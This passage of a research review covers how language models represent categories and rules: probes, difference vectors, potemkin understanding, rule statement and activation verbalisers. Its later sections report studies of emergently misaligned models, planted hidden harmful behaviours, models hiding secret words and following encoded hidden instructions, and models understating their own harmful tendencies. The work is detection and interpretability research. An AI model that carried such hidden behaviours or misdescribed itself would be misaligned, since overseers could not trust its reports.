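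Models also look much better when researchers ask them for ratings, as with Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings of nouns. But those ratings didn't cover typicality, and Shani and colleagues could not test closed models like Claude because their embeddings are not available, so part of the gap may come from comparing older models with newer ones. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask an open model to rate Rosch's items for typicality, and also train a probe on its activations for some categories and test it on others. If the ratings and the probe both did well while cosine similarity did badly, the measure would explain the low correlations. The correlations below 0.2 show that these models do not represent typicality as overall closeness to the category name, but the models may still represent it in another way.

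### What the compression score measures

Shani and colleagues explain the missing nuance by compression. On their account, models pack concepts into tight, efficient groups, while people keep looser groups that preserve more meaning. They score each grouping on two quantities. The first is complexity, which is how many bits you learn about an item's identity when someone tells you its group:

$$I(X;C)=\log_2|X|-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}|C_c|\log_2|C_c|$$

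where $|X|$ is the number of items and $|C_c|$ the number in group $c$. Picking out one of eight items takes $\log_2 8=3$ bits. If the items fall into two groups of four, knowing the group still leaves four candidates, or 2 bits, so the complexity is $3-2=1$ bit. With all eight in one group it is 0, and with every item in its own group it is 3.

This number depends only on the sizes of the groups. Four birds and four chairs have a complexity of 1 bit whether the birds are together or each group mixes two birds with two chairs. What the groups contain matters only for distortion, the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. The full score adds the two:

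$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of item $i$, $\bar e_c$ is the centre of its group, and $\beta$, which Shani and colleagues set to 1, is the weight given to distortion. A lower score means a more efficient grouping. The groups that k-means found in the models' embeddings always scored lower than the human categories, which the researchers take as evidence that models and people organise concepts differently.

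But the method nearly guarantees this result. K-means looks for the groups with the least distortion, and people have no embeddings of their own, so the distortion of their categories has to be calculated from the model's. Take four items that a model places at 0, 1, 9 and 10 on a line. K-means pairs the neighbours, for a distortion of 0.25. If people pair 0 with 9 and 1 with 10, perhaps because of what the things are for, the distortion is 20.25. The complexity is 1 bit either way, so the human grouping scores worse, at 21.25 against 1.25. This shows only that people's categories are not the tightest clusters in the model's space, which we could already infer from a match of 0.55 rather than 1. The score doesn't measure whether people's concepts are richer. It also doesn't seem to track ability, since the researchers found no significant relationship among 13 models between the score and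 results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

### Difference vectors for what could happen

Distances measured over a whole embedding can hide a fine distinction, so many researchers look for the direction in which a model's activations change when the distinction does. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this for the plausibility of events. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible and with yesterday inconceivable. People sort such cases easily, but it's hard to say exactly where the impossible ends and the inconceivable begins.

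For each pairing of the four categories, they built what they call a modal difference vector:

1. They gave the model two sentences that differed in one phrase, such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" (impossible) and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh" (inconceivable).
2. They recorded the activation at the full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence, and subtracted one sentence's activation from the other's.
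3. They averaged these differences over many pairs, so that whatever was peculiar to cakes or freezers tended to cancel out.
4. To classify two new sentences, they multiplied each one's activation by the vector, number by number, and added up the products. The sentence with the higher total counted as the one further along in that direction.

In symbols, with $r_i^{+}$ and $r_i^{-}$ for the two activations in pair $i$, and $r(x)$ for the activation of a new sentence $x$,

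$$\bar v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^{+}-r_i^{-}\right),\qquad \text{score}(x)=r(x)\cdot\bar v$$

If activations had two numbers and two pairs gave the differences (2, 1) and (4, −1), the vector would be (3, 0). New sentences with activations (5, 7) and (1, 9) would then score 15 and 3. The second number would not affect the score because its differences, 1 and −1, average to zero.

Lepori and colleagues built the vectors from one collection of sentences and tested them on three others, which contained different violations, such as a person born with wings or a laptop that buys a teacher. They compared the vectors with the probability the model gave each whole sentence, since nonsensical sentences should be less probable than sensible ones. In the models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors did as well as sentence probability or better, sometimes by a wide margin. Sentence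 probability systematically failed on pairs such as "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" and the same sentence with "traveler." "Microscope" fits the topic but makes the sentence nonsensical, while a traveler is only an unlikely funder. The vectors still told the two sentences apart. In smaller models, the vectors did worse, sometimes worse than sentence probability.

The labels so far came from experts. The researchers next tested whether the same vectors could predict how ordinary people divide over a scenario. They scored each sentence on three vectors (probable to improbable, improbable to impossible, and impossible to inconceivable). They then used logistic regression to predict from these scores what share of people would choose each answer. For each sentence, they made the prediction with a regression fitted on all the others.

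The table shows six of their examples, using Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each scenario describes what someone is about to do, and each figure is the share of people who would call that action possible.

| Scenario | People | Predicted from difference vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
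| Stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Staying awake for five days is a borderline case, and the vectors place it between the clear cases, though five years comes out as more possible than people judge it to be. Lepori and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, but the pattern held across their three sets of human judgements. The vectors predicted those judgements better than sentence probability or other directions in the activations, including random ones. They also better predicted the entropy of people's answers, a measure of how divided people were.

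By contrast, the repeated answers of four small models that labelled emotions had hardly become more varied on the comments that divided people. The topics and models differ, but the comparison suggests that a model's activations can carry information about borderline cases that does not show in the spread of its answers. However, Lepori and colleagues used people's answers to fit the regression. The model's activations put the sentences in a useful order, and the human data determined where along that order people start to disagree.

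A sentence's score on the vector from impossible to inconceivable correlated mainly with how easily people could picture the sentence, according to ratings from an earlier study. Perhaps people tell the impossible from the inconceivable by trying to picture what a sentence describes, a hypothesis that Lepori and colleagues suggest testing on people. Measurements inside a model could therefore help researchers find a rule that nobody has yet stated.

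### How categories form during training

Shani and colleagues examined 57 published checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo-7B, covering its training from about 4 billion tokens to about 2.5 trillion. The match between the model's clusters and human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then improved slowly. Meanwhile, the layer with the best match moved from the 29th to the 23rd. They interpret this move as the model finding a more efficient way to store what it had already learned. That's possible, but the match with human categories changed little in this period, so it is hard to tell what the model gained.

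Lepori and colleagues tracked finer distinctions through the training of a later model, OLMo 2 7B. The activations first separated inconceivable events from the others. They next separated probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. The researchers found the same order from small models to large ones and from early layers to late ones. Young children also struggle to tell the improbable from the impossible. But the resemblance may be shallow, because a model could identify many of the inconceivable sentences, such as one about baking inside a sigh, from their rare word combinations alone.

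### A boundary that comes from the way we write

Psychologists speak of categorical perception when people find it easier to tell apart two things on opposite sides of a category boundary than two equally different things on the same side. Speech sounds are the classic case. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for something similar in six open models at the boundary between one-digit and two-digit numbers. The study put the numbers from 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed" and measured how far apart the activations for each pair of numbers were. It then compared these distances with a formula:

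$$d(x,y)=|\log x-\log y|+\lambda\,b(x,y)$$

where $b$ is 1 if the numbers lie on opposite sides of 10 and 0 if they don't. With $\lambda=0$, distance depends only on magnitude, so 9 and 10 are about as far apart as 10 and 11. With $\lambda=1$, crossing the boundary adds a fixed amount, and 9 and 10 end up about eleven times as far apart.

Adding a boundary at 10 or 100 improved the fit at every main layer in all six models. It raised the correlation by 0.02 to 0.09 at 10 and by 0.16 to 0.48 at 100. Adding one around 15, where the number of digits doesn't change, made the fit worse.

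The boundary was strongest in Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, where it explained 27 per cent of the variation in distances beyond what magnitude explained. When Cacioli asked the model whether a number had one digit or two, it was equally likely to give either answer, whatever the number. But it may just have failed at choosing between options A and B, since it also answered at chance when asked which of two numbers was larger. Llama 3 8B is better evidence that a model can encode a distinction it cannot apply. It got at least 99.9 per cent of the size comparisons right but never switched from "one digit" to "two digits". Gemma 2 9B switched at exactly 10.

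The difference in how "9" and "10" are written seems to be enough to produce the boundary between them, which has little to do with concepts. Cacioli ran the same test on temperatures, with the line between cold and hot at about 22 degrees Celsius, and including that boundary made the fit worse in every model. A version of Llama 3 8B without any assistant training showed nearly the same effect for digits as the finished model, so it didn't need that training to learn the category. A sharp boundary inside a model may therefore come from how things are written. The temperature result doesn't show that models lack the concepts of hot and cold, because people don't switch from one word to the other at 22 degrees either. Misra and Rayz had found that a model's scores for such words shift gradually across the scale, which would not show up as a jump.

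### Contested and expert categories

People disagree more persistently about where hate speech begins than about what separates cups from bowls. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, tested whether models separate hate speech from other speech. They took 100 sentences per category, averaged each sentence's activations at the last layer, and divided the typical distance between categories by the typical distance within them. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

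| Pair | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.41 | 1.49 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.36 | 1.51 |
| Hateful and other tweets | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Ponde and colleagues conclude that models separate categories less well as the distinction becomes more ambiguous to people. BERT-large does not quite fit this pattern, since it separates two branches of computer science slightly better than it separates computer science from Shakespeare. The comparison also mixes ambiguity with subject matter, because sentences about encryption use different words from sentences about automata, whereas all the tweets came from the 2020 American election. The labels are rough too, since the tweets labeled hateful include "Worship of dictator trump."

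A ratio near 1 can also hide a clear distinction, as some arithmetic shows. Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, give a formula for an idealised case in which two categories form round clouds of the same size. If the centres are $\Delta$ apart and the clouds have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every direction, the share of items on the wrong side of the midpoint is

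$$P(\text{error})=\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose activations have 1,000 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and hateful tweets differ from the rest by 4 in just one of them. The formula gives an error of about 2 per cent. But the average squared distance is 2,000 within a category and 2,016 between categories, so the ratio of distances is only 1.004. Ponde and colleagues did not train a probe, and they acknowledge that a classifier might still succeed where their ratio shows nothing.

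Zhu and colleagues studied categories for which experts have drawn up a reference. They took posts from 28 Reddit communities, 17 about mental health and 11 about other topics such as jokes or fitness, and averaged the embeddings of each community's posts. They compared the distances between communities with distances based on a table of symptoms, where two conditions that share two out of five symptoms are 0.6 apart. The embeddings came from two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

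The distances matched the symptom table to a measurable degree even among the mental-health communities alone. This matters because the table lists no symptoms for the other communities, so a model could score well overall just by telling mental health from everything else. The larger model matched better, and both models improved after the researchers trained them to recognise the communities. The match remained substantial after the researchers accounted for emotional tone, style and topic. Because the expert table is written knowledge, the match shows that embeddings can recover the structure of a field, but not that they hold the unwritten part of a clinician's judgement. The posts are also sorted by where people chose to write rather than by diagnosis.

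### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe finds only the distinction that its maker labelled. Lepori and colleagues found directions for four kinds of event because experts had already sorted sentences into those four kinds. If the model's activations also separated events that magic could bring about from those it could not, these directions would not have revealed it. But a researcher can train a probe on judgments that people can't explain, so a probe can find a distinction that nobody can state. The trained probe is a list of thousands of weights, which doesn't state the distinction either, so turning activations into sentences takes other methods.

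A probe may also learn the task itself rather than detect something the model had already computed. Cacioli's probe for one-digit and two-digit numbers was perfectly accurate at every main layer of Llama 3 8B, but it had only 17 numbers to separate, and each activation has 4,096 entries. With that many entries, a probe can almost always separate 17 points perfectly under any of the 131,072 possible labelings. One check is to shuffle the labels and see whether the probe still succeeds, and a stricter one is to test it on new material of a different kind, as Lepori and colleagues did. Their method is also less prone to this error because it only averages differences and does not search for the best-fitting weights.

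Even a sound probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so Lepori and colleagues also added their vectors to the activations of two models as they completed sentences. Gemma 2 2B normally continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". With the vector for impossible events it produced "new song", "video game" and "snake", and with the one for inconceivable events "smile" and "good thing". The method didn't always work, and Llama 3.2 3B still wrote about people hitting the ball with a bat when the vector should have produced nonsense. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and they compared the results only with the models' unmodified output. Adding any large vector might make a model's output stranger, so the test also needs a comparison with random vectors of the same size.

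Cacioli's experiment on Llama 3 8B had that control. The study pushed activations along the direction the probe had found and measured how much the model's confidence changed when it chose the larger of two numbers. At layer 5, confidence changed by 0.62, compared with 0.009 for random directions. At layer 16, well inside the range where the boundary was clear, it changed by only 0.018. Cacioli concludes that the layers where a distinction is easiest to read are not the ones causally responsible for the model's choice. The study set the size of each push by the length of the probe's weights, and a probe needs smaller weights when two groups are further apart. The push was therefore probably weakest where the boundary was clearest, which may explain part of the result. Comparing sizes is also a different task from sorting numbers by their digits. Neither experiment tested whether a push changes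 a model's judgment of a borderline case, such as whether someone could stay awake for five days.

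## Whether models can state the rules they apply

People with tacit knowledge sort cases well but explain their sorting badly. A language model could equally have the opposite problem, because it has read many definitions and may recite one without being able to apply it. To find out which problem a model has, researchers have to test whether it can state the rule for a concept and whether it can apply that same rule. The result depends heavily on whether the model learned the rule from published definitions, from examples in its prompt, or from training on examples that it can no longer look up.

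### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as the haiku), nine ideas from game theory (such as the zero-sum game) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. They then had to use each concept by deciding whether an example was an instance of it (classification), writing a new instance that met extra conditions (generation), and changing an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one (editing).

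The models often failed. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled the gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call such failures potemkins, after the sham villages of the story. Their potemkin rate is the share of uses that fail, counting only concepts that the model has defined correctly. For classification they double this share, because a model that guesses will get half the answers right, and they want guessing to score 1:

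$$R_{\text{classify}}=2\,(1-\text{accuracy}),\qquad R_{\text{generate}},\,R_{\text{edit}}=1-\text{accuracy}$$

Suppose a model defines nine out of ten concepts correctly. The tenth is excluded from the scores, however badly the model uses it. On the other nine, the model answers 90 yes-or-no questions and gets 18 wrong. That is 20 per cent, which is doubled to give a classification rate of 0.40. The model then edits 90 examples and gets 36 wrong. That is 40 per cent, which is not doubled, so its editing rate is also 0.40. The two rates are equal even though the model failed twice as often at editing.

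The overall rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is doubled, so the models got about 27.5 per cent of the classifications wrong. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, halves all three rates, but the generation and editing rates were not doubled. Two models have a generation rate of 1.00 in game theory with a standard error of zero, which is possible only if every answer was wrong, not half of them.

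The table gives the plain share of wrong answers in each field, averaged over the seven models.

| Field | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models' performance varied by task, which we would not expect if they were generally unable to apply the concepts they define. They were fairly good at writing examples of psychological biases but much worse at spotting biases in 40 real posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. A model can invent a typical example, but a real post may well be a borderline case, and the correct answer for each post was simply the majority view of three psychologists. In game theory, the models were better at recognising examples than at producing them. But producing them meant writing out tables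 of payoffs under conditions such as using no number twice, so some failures may reflect careless arithmetic. Each model also wrote only one table per concept. Several literary concepts depend on rhyme or syllables, which models cannot hear because they process text as tokens.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept, or no consistent idea. They had each model write an example or a non-example of the concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an instance. GPT-4o's two responses conflicted about 32 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, both of which reason in writing before they answer. (The published scores are again twice as high.) This inconsistency therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed property of language models.

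In another automated test, the models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded their own answers. The grades differed from what the researchers expected about 31 per cent of the time, and o3-mini did no better than average on this test. Mancoridis and colleagues consider this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a lenient grader would miss some errors. But they also asked the models for deliberately wrong answers, so a model that accidentally wrote a correct one and then rightly accepted it would count as having misunderstood.

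### What an exam can show about a model

The study's main argument is about exams. We can test whether people understand a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give that definition, and will get every haiku wrong in the same way. To formalise this, Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation $f$ as a function that marks every relevant string of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), with $f^*$ as the correct one. If $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have, a keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that

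$$f\in F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S\ \Rightarrow\ f=f^*$$

No person answers all the keystone questions correctly without understanding the concept. But the questions rule out only the misunderstandings that people have. A model that can misunderstand the concept in other ways might pass the exam and still misapply it, so Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

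That condition is stronger than it needs to be. The exam would still work if models made mistakes that no human would make, as long as those mistakes showed up in the answers. It would fail only if a model could get the keystone questions right and the rest wrong.

The LessWrong post disputes the premise about people. Students often memorise definitions for exams, so a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding in anyone. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on ten further questions. This supports the claim that the models' grasp was patchy, but we still don't know how patchy people's is, because the researchers didn't give people the same tasks. They argue from selected examples that people who understood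 the concepts would not have made these errors. That's believable when the error is writing a poem that doesn't rhyme, but much less so when it is misjudging whether a stranger on Reddit is being naively cynical.

The framework also assumes a single correct interpretation under which everything is either valid or invalid, with no borderline cases. This assumption suits a haiku better than it suits most concepts that people use but cannot define.

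Nobody seems to have repeated the study with models from 2026, and its rates may not apply to current systems, given how much the reasoning models differed from GPT-4o in consistency. The nearest later work is *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), in which six models judged whether definitions were correct. They were much better at detecting mistakes than at accepting correct definitions, and sometimes rejected a correct one for lacking a requirement they had made up. A model that can produce a good definition may therefore still judge definitions poorly.

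### Rules learned from examples in the prompt

Models have an advantage in stating a textbook concept because its definition is in print. Researchers can remove this advantage by making up a rule and showing the model only labelled examples. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, used lists of five words labelled true or false by rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". They included tricky cases, such as "parisian" where the rule required "paris", to check that a model had learned the intended rule and not a similar one.

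After fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, an early GPT-3 model classified more than 90 per cent of both ordinary and tricky lists correctly for ten kinds of rule. When asked to write down the rule, with labelled examples still in the prompt, it was wrong all 200 times. After further training on correct explanations, it still never stated the rule correctly for seven of the ten kinds. This looks like tacit knowledge, although the rules were simple enough for a child to state. The model may have failed partly because the fine-tuning had taught it to answer only "true" or "false". But it sometimes failed even when it only had to pick the right rule from two options.

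Sherburn and colleagues tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 on the three kinds of rule that each model applied best. GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72 per cent of the time without any fine-tuning, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-3.

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, examined whether GPT-4 sorts by the rule it states. They adapted an experiment in which people learned a made-up adjective, such as "wudsy", from sets of coloured shapes. Before each new set, GPT-4 saw the correct labels for all the earlier sets. It then stated a rule for the adjective and labelled the new shapes. The researchers translated these rules into code to check separately whether GPT-4's labels followed its own rule, whether the rule fitted the earlier examples, and whether the rule was correct.

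For the 34 rules that combined features with words like "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4's labels matched its stated rule 96.3 per cent of the time, but only 44.1 per cent of its final rules were equivalent to the true rule. The other 78 rules depended on comparisons with the rest of the set, such as "same colour as another object", and GPT-4 got none of those right. It tended to string together features of the positive examples it had seen, as in "large circle or medium triangle or (small circle and (not green))".

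GPT-4's labels matched its stated rules even when those rules were faulty, which shows that the two are linked. If both were usually right, they would mostly match without any link. In a sample of the harder rules, however, the stated rules fitted only 76.6 per cent of the earlier labels, yet GPT-4's new labels followed those faulty rules 95.5 per cent of the time. Loo and colleagues infer that the rule and the labels come from a common representation.

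A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 just followed its own instructions, because it wrote the rule first and then predicted the labels from text that included the rule. When the researchers did not ask for a rule, its accuracy on the last quarter of the shapes was higher, at 98.7 per cent instead of 93.4 for the simpler rules and 73.7 instead of 68.7 for the harder ones. Perhaps GPT-4 sorts by something better than the rule it would state, and having to state one makes it switch to a cruder method. The difference is small and comes from one run per list, so this is only a suggestion. If it is right, GPT-4 resembles the people in the original study, whose descriptions were generally much vaguer than the rules they seemed to be using.

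Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) measured stating and applying separately, with a text game called Hero's Journey. A warrior must defeat a guardian, and the guardian's class and role determine which weapon will work, or which steps the warrior must take and in what order. The model reads accounts of earlier adventures, from which it can work out the rule, and then plays. In a separate test, it describes the rule and gets a score from 0 to 2. The score for playing rewards models that succeed quickly:

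$$\text{score}=\text{success rate}\times\frac{n/t-1}{n-1}$$

where $t$ is the number of attempts the model needed and $n$ the number it would take to try everything. With $n=10$, success on the first attempt earns 1, success on the second 0.44, and success on the tenth 0.

Across six models and eight tasks, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. The figure for people comes from only seven participants, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The models' correlation was 0.72 on tasks that required choosing the right item and 0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance, on tasks that required working out steps. These correlations also don't show that a model follows the rule it states, because both scores would be higher on easy tasks and for generally capable models even if the two abilities were unrelated.

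The mismatches are more informative. Some models, most visibly Gemini 3.1 Flash, played better than people who had stated the rule equally badly. Zheng and colleagues suspect copying, because a model can sometimes succeed by picking an item that has already appeared in the accounts. When they varied the number of accounts, performance on one task rose and fell with the chance of succeeding this way. But they ran this check on GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, not Gemini, so Gemini may have learned something it couldn't state. Models also sometimes stated a rule better than they applied it. GPT-5.4-mini did better when it could name the correct item or process than when it had to act it out over many turns, so some failures to apply a rule are failures to carry out a plan.

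Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, found a similar mismatch with numbers. They gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its value at other positions, one position per conversation. Together, the answers often formed a coherent curve, such as a rising straight line. They then showed the models the same points and asked them to choose a description from a fixed list. In some trials, a model answered "unclear" although its own predictions rose steadily, and in one, a model called an increasing pattern a decreasing line.

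Lei and Cooper conclude that describing a shape requires a different computation from predicting a value. They support this with a handful of representative trials and give no overall failure rate. "Unclear" may have been the right answer, because many different curves pass through a few points. The model could not give that answer in the prediction task, which required a number. This ambiguity does less to explain why the model described a rising line as falling.

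### Behaviour learned in training

In all these experiments, the model could look at the examples while it stated the rule. If a model learned the behaviour in training and has no examples in front of it, a correct description has to come from what training changed inside it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts the best-known experiment of this kind, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour without describing it. The models could sometimes describe the behaviour anyway. A model trained on code with security flaws, for example, could state "The code I write is insecure".

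Later tests partly support this. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that had become harmful through fine-tuning on trivia described themselves as more harmful, and their descriptions shifted back after the researchers retrained them to behave well. The shifts were weaker and less consistent in models trained on code.

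Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that leads a model to describe its own behaviour. They fine-tuned models by training only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and found that the simplest possible adapter was enough. Adding a single fixed list of numbers to the model's activations reproduced most of the adapter's effect. Different tasks had separate representations, so the models had not acquired a general ability to observe themselves. A single shift that changes both how a model behaves and how it describes itself would explain why the two match, without the model needing to examine its own behaviour.

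More specific rules can produce the opposite result. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), researchers trained a model to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. Compliance rose from 4 to 90 per cent, while the model's score for listing its constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Here too, a model applies a rule it cannot state, but probably only because training that discourages it from writing an ingredient's name also discourages it from naming that ingredient in a list of things to avoid. The researchers found signs of this with a second training method, which taught the model to suppress the words whatever the context. The model's verbal reports still predicted, more accurately than a probe did, which ingredients it would avoid, so the failure was specific to listing the constraints on request.

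Researchers can also train a model to describe its own hidden behaviour, such as giving harmful advice only on a particular topic. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, built an adapter that does this for fine-tuned models. It detected all seven behaviours they had planted, including one that had spread well beyond what one would expect from the training data. An earlier adapter missed some of the behaviours and consistently reported wrong ones in their place. The new one roughly halved the rate of such false reports but didn't eliminate them, so its descriptions still need checking against what the model does.

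### Report or second guess

A model's stated rule may be accurate because the model has access to how it sorts items, or because it guessed well from evidence available to anyone. People also guess at their own reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did when they explained their choice of stockings. To distinguish access from guessing, researchers need to compare a model's account of its rule with what an outsider could have inferred.

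In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to predict how often they would behave in a certain way in different situations. The study covered nine tests of behaviour, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user pushes back, and correlated the predictions with what the models did. The correlation was 0.04 when a model saw only a description of the situation and 0.24 when it saw the exact test questions. It was 0.28 when they asked the same model about "capable AI agents in general", so the predictions were no worse when the question wasn't about the model itself. A model's predictions about itself also fitted its own behaviour only slightly better than they fitted the behaviour of other models, by 0.02.

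Seeing a record of their own behaviour gave models no special insight into it either. Models shown how they had behaved in other situations scored 0.19, while an outside model shown the same record scored 0.28. Models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. Fine-tuning a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour the model was supposed to predict.

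According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, however, Binder and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models had trained on records of it. So models may have some access to their own tendencies under favourable conditions, but Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that we can't count on it when we simply ask. Their study covered tendencies such as giving in to pressure, though, not the rule a model applies in a particular act of sorting.

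None of these studies made the equivalent comparison for rules learned from examples in the prompt. Loo and colleagues could have given the same coloured shapes to a second model and checked whether its stated rule predicted GPT-4's labels as well as GPT-4's own rule did. If so, GPT-4's rule would be a guess that any competent reader of the examples could make. They would also need to collect the labels in a separate conversation, so that the stated rule could not influence them. Until someone does this, when a model states its rule separately from its sorting, as in the text game, it is safer to treat the rule as a second guess from the examples than as a report of the rule it used. When the model states the rule first, the rule probably helps to produce the labels, but that doesn't tell us how the model would have sorted without it.

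The best evidence that models do more than guess at their rules comes from fine-tuned models that describe their behaviour without seeing any examples of it. But they mostly describe broad behaviour, such as being harmful or writing insecure code, which is much easier to put into words than the line between "untie" and "unhang". GPT-3 and the model that avoided ingredients most clearly showed the pattern typical of tacit knowledge, applying a rule without being able to state it. In both cases, though, the rule was easy to state, and narrow training may have damaged the model's ability to state it. When models failed with textbook concepts, they usually defined the concept well but used it poorly. None of these experiments used a concept that people cannot define, because the researchers needed a known rule to mark the answers against.

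## Translating internal states into words

A model's stated rule may be no better than an outsider's guess, so some researchers study its activations instead. A probe can detect only a distinction that someone has already labelled. A verbaliser, which is a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language, could in principle name a distinction that nobody had thought to look for. Its descriptions are hard to verify, because nobody can check a sentence by eye against the several thousand numbers that make up an activation.

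### Questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built verbalisers that answer questions. They ran the model under study on a text and recorded its activations. They then gave the oracle, a further-trained copy of the same model, a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" and a row of placeholder tokens, and added one recorded activation at each placeholder. The oracle had to answer without seeing the text. If $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$ after its second layer and $v_i$ is the recorded one, the oracle continues from

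$$h_i'=h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The scaling gives each recorded activation the same length as the one it joins, so activations from different layers arrive at a similar strength.

The oracles trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions given to the studied model, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, for example whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the recorded stretch. Researchers can create this last task from any document.

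One test used 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each of which had learned to hint at a secret word such as "moon" without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. In another test, models followed hidden instructions they had received in encoded form, and the oracle scored 59 per cent against 52. On one of the three tests of secrets, the oracle did worse than a method that never looked inside the model. That method was to write the start of a user's message, such as "The secret is", and let the model finish it.

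These results show that researchers can read out information that a model does not state. But that information consisted of words and facts that anyone could write down, as did the answers used to train the oracles. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that an oracle gives an answer even when it has little evidence for one, because it was not trained to express doubt.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

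An oracle also depends on someone asking the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did away with the question. Their method, which they developed at Anthropic, uses two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives one activation in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
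2. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads only the description and produces an activation.
3. The researchers measure the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, and train both copies to make it smaller.

Another researcher, Chalnev, independently arrived at a closely related method.

This goal does not require readable English, and the verbaliser wrote nonsense without preparation. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty then kept the verbaliser close to its initial way of writing.

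They score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ the average of all activations. The bottom of the fraction is the error one would make by ignoring the description and always guessing the average. If that baseline error is 100 and the reconstructor's error is 30, the score is $1-30/100=0.7$. The summaries alone got the autoencoders to about 0.3 or 0.4, and further training brought them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

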